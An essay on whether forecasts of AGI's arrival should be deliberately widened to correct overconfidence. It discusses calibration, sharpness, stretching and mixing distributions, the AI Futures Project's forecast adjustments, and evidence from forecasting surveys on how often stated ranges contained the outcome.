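# Should AI forecasts be deliberately widened to correct for overconfidence?

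## What does it mean to widen a forecast?

Widening a forecast means deliberately spreading its probability over a broader range of outcomes than the forecaster first gave, in order to correct for the common human habit of being too sure. The advice is old. Alpert and Raiffa, two decision researchers who reported in 1969 on their attempts to train people in assessing probabilities, put it as a plea, which Park and Budescu (2015) quote in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (An extreme fractile is, for instance, the value that the truth has, in the forecaster's view, only a 1% chance of exceeding.)

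The advice has a new use in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Many people now publish dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found central estimates in the 2030s among prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median for the same question in 2022. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. This is reason to suspect that some forecasters were too sure, but not proof, since a large shift can be a sensible response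 to new evidence.

### A date as a distribution

A forecast that gives a single year for AGI doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A probability distribution does, by dividing 100% of the probability among all the possible dates. A few percentiles describe its shape. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AGI has arrived. AGI is as likely to arrive before the median, or 50th percentile, as after it. The span from the 10th to the 90th percentile is the 80% interval, and over many forecasts such intervals should contain the actual outcome 80% of the time.

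Forecasts of when AGI will arrive usually have a long tail on the late side, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses an example from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this forecast as "4 years" because almost everyone would take that to mean something like three to five years.

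The running example here is an invented forecast of AGI's arrival, with its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 2, 5 and 12.5 years from now. The gaps on either side of the median are unequal in years (3 and 7.5) but equal as ratios, since 5 is 2.5 times 2 and 12.5 is 2.5 times 5. A normal curve, the symmetrical bell curve, therefore fits the forecast when drawn over the logarithm of the number of years. Its centre is ln 5, about 1.61. Its standard deviation is ln 2.5 divided by 1.2816, about 0.715, because the 90th percentile of any normal curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the centre. Converted back to years, the curve peaks at about three, with a 24% chance of arrival by then, much as in Kokotajlo's forecast. There is about a 1% chance of arrival within the first year and about a 3% chance of a wait of more than twenty years. The curve leaves out the possibility that AGI never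 comes, which a real forecaster would have to add.

### Calibration and sharpness

Widening a forecast is meant to correct overprecision, which is being too sure of an estimate, so that the distribution is narrower than the facts warrant. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence, overestimation and overplacement. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated herself, and if she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision doesn't depend on whether an estimate is too high or too low. A forecaster who is sure that AGI is thirty years away can be just as overprecise as one who is sure that it is two years away, so correcting overprecision need not correct forecasts that are systematically too early or too late.

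Detecting overprecision requires counting how many of a judge's stated intervals contain the true value. The share that do is the hit rate, and Park and Budescu call a judge perfectly calibrated when it matches the stated confidence. If only 60 of a hundred 90% intervals contain the true value, they are too narrow on average; if 98 do, they are too wide. Otto and Lee (2026) write in *Wanna Bet?*, a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, that outcomes should fall within a 90% interval about 90% of the time, "not 30% or 100%". Single probabilities work the same way. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Checking calibration therefore takes a long series of forecasts, but the arrival of AGI is a single event. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts, those whose outcome is known, among the main weaknesses of the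 field.

Calibration is also rather easy to achieve. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) points out, a weather forecaster in a place where it rains on 30% of days can be calibrated by saying "30%" every morning, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulates 10,000 rounds of forecasting. In each round, a computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a normal curve centred on that number. An "ideal" forecaster knows the number and centres each forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and always gives the long-run distribution of all outcomes (the base rate). Their 90% intervals contained the outcome almost equally often (90.0% of the time for the ideal forecaster and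 90.7% for the climatological one), but the ideal intervals were 3.29 units wide and the climatological ones 4.65. The extra width comes purely from using less information, as *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) explains for the same pair of forecasters.

The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes that a forecast with all its probability on one value is perfectly sharp but may be far from the truth. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that whoever manages this arrives at the ideal forecast. They also showed that the conjecture needs a demanding notion of calibration, by constructing a forecaster who passes a weaker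 test while being sharper than the ideal. The principle is a reason to widen an overprecise forecast until its hit rate is right, and then to stop.

People strongly favour sharpness in everyday speech. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives the example of a dinner guest who says "5:30ish" rather than "Between 5 and 8", even though only the wider answer might deserve 90% confidence. A reader of that essay replied that people probably talk in something like 50% ranges, and are only being asked to widen them when somebody wants a 90% range. That seems right, and it suggests another way to view the correction. If 80% intervals like the one in the running example contain the truth only half the time, a forecaster can keep the range of 2 to 12.5 years and relabel it a 50% interval. The new 80% interval must then be wider, so relabelling is equivalent to widening.

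### Four operations with one name

Widening an AI forecast can mean any of four operations, and these do not all change the forecast in the same direction.

Stretching multiplies the width of a distribution around its median by a fixed factor k, called the stretch factor. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman advises stretching on the logarithmic scale when a quantity must be positive, as a waiting time must. On the ordinary scale, a large k can push the early end of a range of dates into the past. On the logarithmic scale, a percentile q becomes m × (q/m)^k, where m is the median. Gelman tried the method on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady, stretching a range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards by a factor of 1.5 to about 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already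 inside the first range, so the stretch was not needed in this case. He starts from a naive range because people who know about overprecision may have widened their ranges already and would then correct twice. In the running example, stretching leaves the median at five years, moves the early end closer to the present and moves the late end further out.

Moving the median later corrects a bias rather than overprecision. Forecasters do it when they suspect that a model leaves out obstacles. In the 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a group that regularly forecasts AI milestones, one member recalled putting the median for a superhuman coder at 2030, rather than the December 2028 given by the group's earlier model, because of unknown unknowns. In the running example, moving the whole range later makes arrival within two years less likely, whereas stretching the range makes it more likely.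 Anyone preparing for a very early AGI would want to know which adjustment a cautious forecaster had made.

A mixture is a weighted average of two or more distributions. If most of the weight stays on the running example and a little goes to a much broader distribution with the same median, the middle of the curve hardly changes, while very early and very late dates gain probability. In Forethought's essay, Ord suggests that a mixture of three experts' forecasts with widely separated medians would be a reasonable choice. But how much a mixture widens a forecast depends on how much its component distributions differ. The AI Futures Project combines three methods of predicting when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, its milestone at which AI can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The three methods gave such similar dates that Kokotajlo, a member of the group, became slightly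 more confident.

A forecaster can also move a single probability towards an anchor, such as 50%, a historical base rate or the average of other people's answers. Another member of the group thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% chance by January 2035 were "too confident", and reduced them to 60% and 80%. We can't tell from those two figures whether the median moved later or the range widened, because either change would lower both probabilities. The choice of anchor can determine whether a probability rises or falls. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe could, in the name of humility, raise it towards 50% or lower it towards a base rate of 1%.

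### The dispute

The case for deliberately widening forecasts starts from experiments on overconfidence. Moore and Healy report that when people give 90% intervals for numerical facts, fewer than half of the intervals contain the answer. If AI forecasters are similarly overconfident, their ranges need widening too. Ord favours broad ranges for a different reason, arguing that lasting disagreement among well-informed people makes a narrow range unreasonable. Critics have three objections. The first, which goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is that repeatedly widening a forecast for the sake of humility moves it towards ignorance and discards what the forecaster knew. The second is that widening all forecasts uniformly obscures real differences between forecasters, some of whom may have had good grounds for their confidence. The third is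 that a range running from next year into the next century may be too wide for a government or a company to act on. The proposed alternatives mostly leave the middle of the forecast unchanged. Forecasters can mix in a rival model or use fat tails, which put more probability on extreme dates than a normal curve with the same central range. Sarma and colleagues would rather have planners use forecasts to build scenarios than treat them as point estimates to optimise around. Even Alpert and Raiffa, who pleaded with people to spread out their ranges, did not think that telling them to do so was enough, because, in the passage that Gelman quotes, they had found so much variation between questions and between people.

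## Who widens AI forecasts on purpose, and how?

Toby Ord and the members of the AI Futures Project both widen forecasts on purpose, but in different ways. Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a long span of years. The project's members build a numerical model of AI progress, then change the model's dates by hand. They publish the figures from before and after these changes, so outsiders can see what each person adjusted and how the adjustments have held up.

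### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought is about transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it had goals its makers did not intend). His argument has two premises.

One reason to widen a forecast is that well-informed people still disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts a narrow range around either date must think the other side is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. But Ord says that when two people are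 equally well informed and equally careful, the other person sees more clearly half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

The other premise is that many of these people hold wide distributions. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, for example, runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also cites leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, all with 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, with about a one in five chance of transformative AI in the next five years.

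Ord describes his distribution as similar in shape to Kokotajlo's but broader. It is about four times as broad in years, but only about 9% wider on a logarithmic scale, because the late end of Ord's range is 33 times as far away as the early end, compared with about 25 times for Kokotajlo's. Most of the visible difference comes from Ord's later median, which is 12 years away rather than 4. The running example (2, 5 and 12.5 years) is much narrower than either and would need a stretch factor of about 1.9 to become as wide as Ord's.

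Ord offers no formula for finding the right width. The closest he comes is suggesting a mix of three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves overlapped a good deal. Since then Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier, as one would expect if both had been a little too sure in 2023, though two people are a very small sample.

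Ord's argument doesn't depend on overprecision. He cites no hit rates, and the argument would hold even if every forecaster he mentions were perfectly calibrated, because a reader would still not know which of them to believe. But because it rests on disagreement, it gives no reason to widen a narrow range that all the experts share, even though they could all be relying on the same faulty trend. His two premises are also slightly in tension, since experts whose distributions are already wide may have already allowed for disagreement. Somebody who mixes such forecasts and then widens the result to correct for overconfidence may be making the same correction two or three times. The argument seems sound as advice to readers and planners, whom Ord wants to prepare for both early and late arrival, and to newcomers and forecasters who follow others. It is weaker as advice to a specialist with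 a specific reason for thinking that the other side is wrong.

### Adjusting a model by hand

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the coding time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The project extrapolates this trend to the level its members think the Automated Coder (AC) would need, allowing for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development. Each forecaster enters ranges for the uncertain quantities, and many simulated runs give a distribution of dates. The forecaster then adjusts this distribution for whatever the model leaves out to produce the all-things-considered forecast.

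In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC with Eli Lifland's inputs. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reason was that the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes. He also suspected a shortage of training data would slow progress more than the model assumed.

His adjustment both delays the forecast and stretches its late side, which are two of the operations called widening. Counting from the end of 2025, he moved the median from about 4.9 years away to 6.5, an increase of a third. Lengthening the time to every date by a third would have moved the 90th percentile only to about 2074, so he stretched the late side as well. The delay matters most at the early end. In the running example, the same delay cuts the chance of arrival within two years from 10% to about 5%.

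Lifland corrected for omissions that make the model too slow as well as those that make it too fast. He raised the probability of superintelligence within three years of AC from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo used the same model with his own inputs but adjusted the result differently. He had reasons to go earlier, including private information, and reasons to go later, including a wish to err on the side of caution. He also distrusted the METR trend. His inputs gave AC in about 2029 with the steepening curve he preferred, but 2034 with a plain exponential curve. He kept the median where it was and added probability on both sides, ending with about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still no AGI in 2050. This is close to stretching in the strict sense, though he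 chose the amounts by judgement.

Brendan Halstead joined the forecasts in August 2026. He lowered the model's chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If both distributions have the shape of the running example, he moved the median about half a year later and widened the distribution by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3.

The August update from the AI Futures Project also changed what its members forecast. They had not previously agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. A forecast of the actual date would also have to include the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would lengthen the late tail.

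### Three methods that agreed

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because three methods agreed. The first estimated the capability an AC needs using METR's time horizon, the second using the leading AI company's revenue, and the third using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Some narrowing was to be expected, since a member of the AI Futures Project had earlier told a reader that uncertainty should normally shrink as data come in. Whether the agreement justified the narrowing depends on how independent the three methods were.

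The simple version of the uplift method depends heavily on judgement, and different inputs can give dates more than two years apart. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives 15 months instead. Keeping the five-month doubling time but starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, gives 44 months.

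The three answers are only partly independent, though Kokotajlo called them independent. He did guess the inputs without working out the dates they implied. Lifland told the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he, too, had set one group of inputs without knowing what they would imply, although he called reliance on intuition "an unavoidable problem" in this kind of forecasting. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months was partly a concession to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower than the surveys implied. All three methods also feed into one model, so an error in its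 assumptions about computing power or about how AI speeds up research would shift all three dates together.

A reader of the AI Futures Project quoted its website as giving November 2026, October 2027 and May 2031 for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of Kokotajlo's uplift-based forecast. If all three methods had independent errors of that size, their medians would usually be far apart. When the medians nearly coincide, either each method is more accurate than its range implies, or the methods share most of their uncertainty. Kokotajlo leaned towards the first explanation. The methods' shared inputs make the second more likely, and in that case their agreement is little reason to narrow the forecast.

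He also pointed to a fourth method, which compares events with the scenario *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75%, a pace at which AC would arrive in mid-2027. This method uses actual events, but the two helped write the scenario and chose the measures for grading it.

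A reader commenting on a forum copy of the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were no closer together than before, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". By Ord's reasoning, a lasting disagreement between two colleagues who share a model is a reason for both to widen their forecasts, whatever the three methods imply about either median.

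### The November surprise

Less than three months later the group revised its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high in November 2026. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

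Even a calibrated forecaster sees a 4% surprise once in every 25 forecasts on average, so this one does not prove that the August distributions were too narrow. But it concerned how much AI speeds up research, which is one of the model's central quantities, and it came from the part of the model that all three methods shared. It also fell on the early side, where Kokotajlo's narrowing and Halstead's cuts had both removed probability.

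The new dates may not be right either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of the revisions should have come months earlier, since the AI companies had already been describing their faster pace.

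### Did lengthening pay off?

Lifland has defended his habit of moving dates later by citing its record. He is the member who chose 2030 for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat harder than AC, when the first model gave December 2028. In December 2025 he wrote "I'm glad I did", because 2030 by then looked closer to the truth, and he repeated this almost word for word in August 2026. His published dates since then make the claim harder to support.

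| Date of forecast | Milestone | Model's median | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Not stated | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027, after fitting to METR's estimate | Probably during 2027 |

The claim had support by December 2025. The AI Futures Project had rebuilt its model, and the forecast date for a superhuman coder had moved three to five years later, more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. About two of those years came from correcting how the old model treated AI's contribution to research. Lifland told AXRP that the old model assumed doubling the speed of research would double the speed of progress, when each further improvement is actually harder to find. The old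 model also had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from early AI systems. Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes like these and had expected them to make the forecast too early.

But Lifland was judging one forecast against a later one, which soon changed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, put his median for AC at mid-2030, slightly earlier than the December model's unadjusted output. Three months of news had therefore offset his entire latest adjustment. New AI systems had kept to the fast trend, and he had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the first model's forecast of December 2028 will have been closer than Lifland's 2030.

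He had also lengthened his forecasts once before, with a worse result. In 2021 his median for AGI was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He then saw only a little more than a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, but by April 2025 his median was 2031.

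The mistakes found in 2025 and 2026 went in both directions. The project's members first found that they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research, and lowered their estimate of it. Eleven months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario they had come to regard as too fast. A forecaster who expects unknown mistakes of this kind has better reason to widen the forecast on both sides, as Kokotajlo did in December 2025, than to move every date later.

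## How do we know that forecasts about AI are too narrow?

For more than fifty years, experiments have found that people give ranges that are too narrow, though mostly when answering quiz questions. The record for AI forecasts is shorter and more mixed. In several well-known cases, AI scored far above the forecasters' ranges, but in a large recent survey, the 80% ranges contained the actual outcome almost 80% of the time.

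### Evidence from experiments

Alpert and Raiffa asked people for the 25th and 75th percentiles of quantities they didn't know. The true value should have fallen between the two about half the time, but it did so only about a third of the time. Later researchers have mostly asked for 90% ranges, which typically contain the truth only 40% to 60% of the time. People also seem to pay little attention to the percentage. In one experiment, people's 99% ranges were statistically indistinguishable in width from their 75% ranges.

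The philosopher Kevin Dorst and his coauthor Matthew Mandelkern think these results are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. They build on work by Yaniv and Foster, who found in the 1990s that people give up some accuracy to be more informative. A narrow range is less likely to be right than a wide one, but more useful to the listener. If people asked for a 90% range think they are being asked for a useful guess, they will answer too narrowly even when they know they could easily be wrong.

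There is some evidence that people know their ranges are too narrow. When experimenters asked people for ten 90% ranges and then asked how many of the ten were right, the average answer was six rather than nine. The wording of the question also matters. In an experiment that Dorst cites, people who were asked directly for an 80% range captured the right answer 39% of the time, but people who were asked for the low end and the high end in separate questions captured it 57% of the time. Dorst's explanation is that people narrow a range to make it more informative, but a single endpoint is no more informative for being close to the middle. He and Mandelkern also simulated people whose beliefs were perfectly calibrated but who gave informative guesses when asked for ranges, and those ranges also captured the right answer far too rarely.

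One of Dorst's readers objected that if people understand what a 90% range is and are being paid to be calibrated, it is irrational for them to answer a different question. Dorst found this reasonable, but said that most of the experiments had not paid people in a way that made calibrated ranges worthwhile. Such a payment scheme is hard to design. If the experimenter pays for every range that contains the true answer, people can give absurdly wide ranges. If the experimenter pays for a hit rate of 90%, they can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and a tenth that is certain to miss.

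An 80% range that contains the truth 57% of the time is mislabelled, and the reason it is too narrow matters little to someone reading the forecast. Dorst's argument matters more for deciding how much to widen the range. AI forecasters usually state their 10th and 90th percentiles separately, so the 57% hit rate is closer to their situation than the 39% rate, and a correction based on 39% would probably be too large.

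In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2022) also question whether the width of a range measures confidence at all. In one of their experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score and could then bet a 20-cent bonus on being within five points. Fans who rated themselves more confident were more likely to bet (a correlation of 0.28), but the width of a fan's 90% range had almost no relation to betting (−0.05). Across ten experiments, Hu and Simmons also found that people who assigned probabilities to all the possible outcomes usually became more confident in their best guess. A forecaster who publishes a full probability distribution for when AGI will arrive may therefore be no less overconfident than one who publishes a single year.

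### Narrow ranges and misplaced ranges

A low hit rate doesn't prove that ranges are too narrow, because ranges of the right width also miss if they are centred in the wrong place. Suppose many people make forecasts like the running example, with a median of 5 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 12.5 years, and only half of these intervals contain the actual date. The intervals might be wide enough but centred too early or too late.

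One possible explanation is that the intervals are too narrow. In that case, the medians are right on average, but the actual dates are spread about 1.9 times as widely as the forecasters think, measured on the logarithmic scale. A quarter of the events then happen before the interval begins and a quarter after it ends. The other possibility is that the forecasters judge the spread correctly but predict dates that are too late, and events arrive in about 40% of the time they expect. Half the events still fall inside the interval, but nearly all the misses are early, and only about one event in 200 arrives after the interval ends.

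Stretching is the right correction for an error of width, but it doesn't correct an error of direction, even when it restores the hit rate. A stretch factor of about 1.65 would bring the hit rate back to 80% here, but the interval would then run from 1.1 to 22.7 years, when a correctly placed interval of about 0.8 to 5 years would contain the truth just as often. The median would still be 5 years when it should be about 2, and in nearly all the remaining misses the event would still happen before the interval begins. Telling the two errors apart therefore requires checking which side the misses fall on, as well as how many there are.

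The experiments in *Wide of the Mark* suggest that misplaced ranges may matter outside AI too. People gave probability distributions for chance events whose true distributions were known, so each answer could be compared with the correct one. The usual explanation of low hit rates is that people generally draw their distributions too narrowly, but in these experiments they drew them too wide. This is a real problem for that explanation, but I would not apply the result directly to AI, because nobody knows the correct distribution for AGI's arrival. Someone who spreads probability too evenly over the possible totals of two dice can still be much too sure of a theory about AI progress.

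### When AI outran the forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard tests) over the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7% and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. In both cases they had given very little probability to scores that high. Progress in video recognition was also somewhat faster than forecast, but progress in recognizing images altered to fool AI systems was slower.

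Dorst's explanation doesn't fit these misses well. Hypermind typically pays its forecasters according to a scoring rule, which grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and its rule rewards calibration. A bigger problem was that the platform limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have kept his MMLU forecast from missing, but that his MATH forecast would very probably have missed anyway. The forecasting group Samotsvety, which had no such limit, had predicted MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

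The size of the MATH miss depended on a single day. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps like this, forecasters have good reason to give a wide range, because even someone who has the trend right can't know whether the next jump will come before the deadline.

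Some forecasters did much better the following year. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Sarma and colleagues note that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by this second year, while superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) still underestimated progress.

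Steinhardt also examined forecasts for 2024 that AI experts and superforecasters had made in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The outcomes were not yet known, so he judged the predictions against the newer Metaculus forecast. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, compared with the 5% a calibrated forecaster would expect. The chance of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile was 15%, lower because they expected faster progress, even though their ranges were narrower. Steinhardt's own median was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% against 80%), but he had put his 95th percentile at 97.5%, compared with their 95%, which cut the chance of exceeding it to 7%. The superforecasters therefore erred mainly by expecting too little progress, while the experts erred mainly by making their ranges too narrow.

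Results are now in for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the organisers describe them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On MATH, MMLU and the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the outcomes that occurred. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and they had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

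All four surprises were in the same direction, which again suggests that the forecasts were misplaced as well as possibly too narrow. But they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. The participants were also too optimistic about some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Someone who responded to the AI results by expecting faster progress in every field would have made the climate forecasts worse.

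### Ranges that held up

Not all AI forecasts have failed in this way. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later review of the survey, found that only one of the experts' 90% ranges had been wrong. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. This record slightly overstates their accuracy, because milestones that haven't been reached yet could still arrive after their ranges end.

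The best evidence on ranges comes from a survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. At the turn of 2025, 421 people predicted how far AI would get by the end of that year, and they could add an 80% range to each of seven forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Hit rate of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; strong human solution = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
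| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

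In total, about 702 of the 906 ranges, or 77%, contained the outcome. This is far better than the hit rates in the quiz experiments, and hardly calls for any widening. The hit rate was lowest for revenue, where the forecasters' central estimate of around $16 billion was far too low. Many of them had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. A better starting figure and a higher growth rate would have helped them more than a wider range around the same estimate.

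The 77% is only a rough guide, because the 906 ranges concern just seven outcomes and a different year could have given a very different figure. Ranges were also optional, and well under half of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Those who did may have been more practised than the rest. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the hit rate for that question may still reflect the lower number. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that every AI forecast needs a large correction.

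Forecasts for 2026 can't be scored yet, and one of them shows the danger of judging too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's longest coding time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. But in November METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that public models were reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but 27 hours is well inside her original range. Likewise, the sharp revision by Lifland and colleagues in the same month can't count as a miss until the events they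 forecast have happened or failed to happen.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Both medians were almost certainly too low, which is again an error of direction.

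### Why AGI dates have no hit rate yet

None of these results comes from forecasts of AGI. A range for AGI's arrival can be scored only when AGI arrives or the range ends, and the ranges that end first belong to the people who expected AGI soonest. Scoring only the ranges that have already ended would give a hit rate of zero, however good the forecasts were as a whole. AGI's arrival will not help much either, because a thousand forecasters with similar ranges will all be right or all be wrong.

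People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute will count it as having arrived when most of its panellists agree that a commercial system can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065, a range that nobody will be able to score for a long time.

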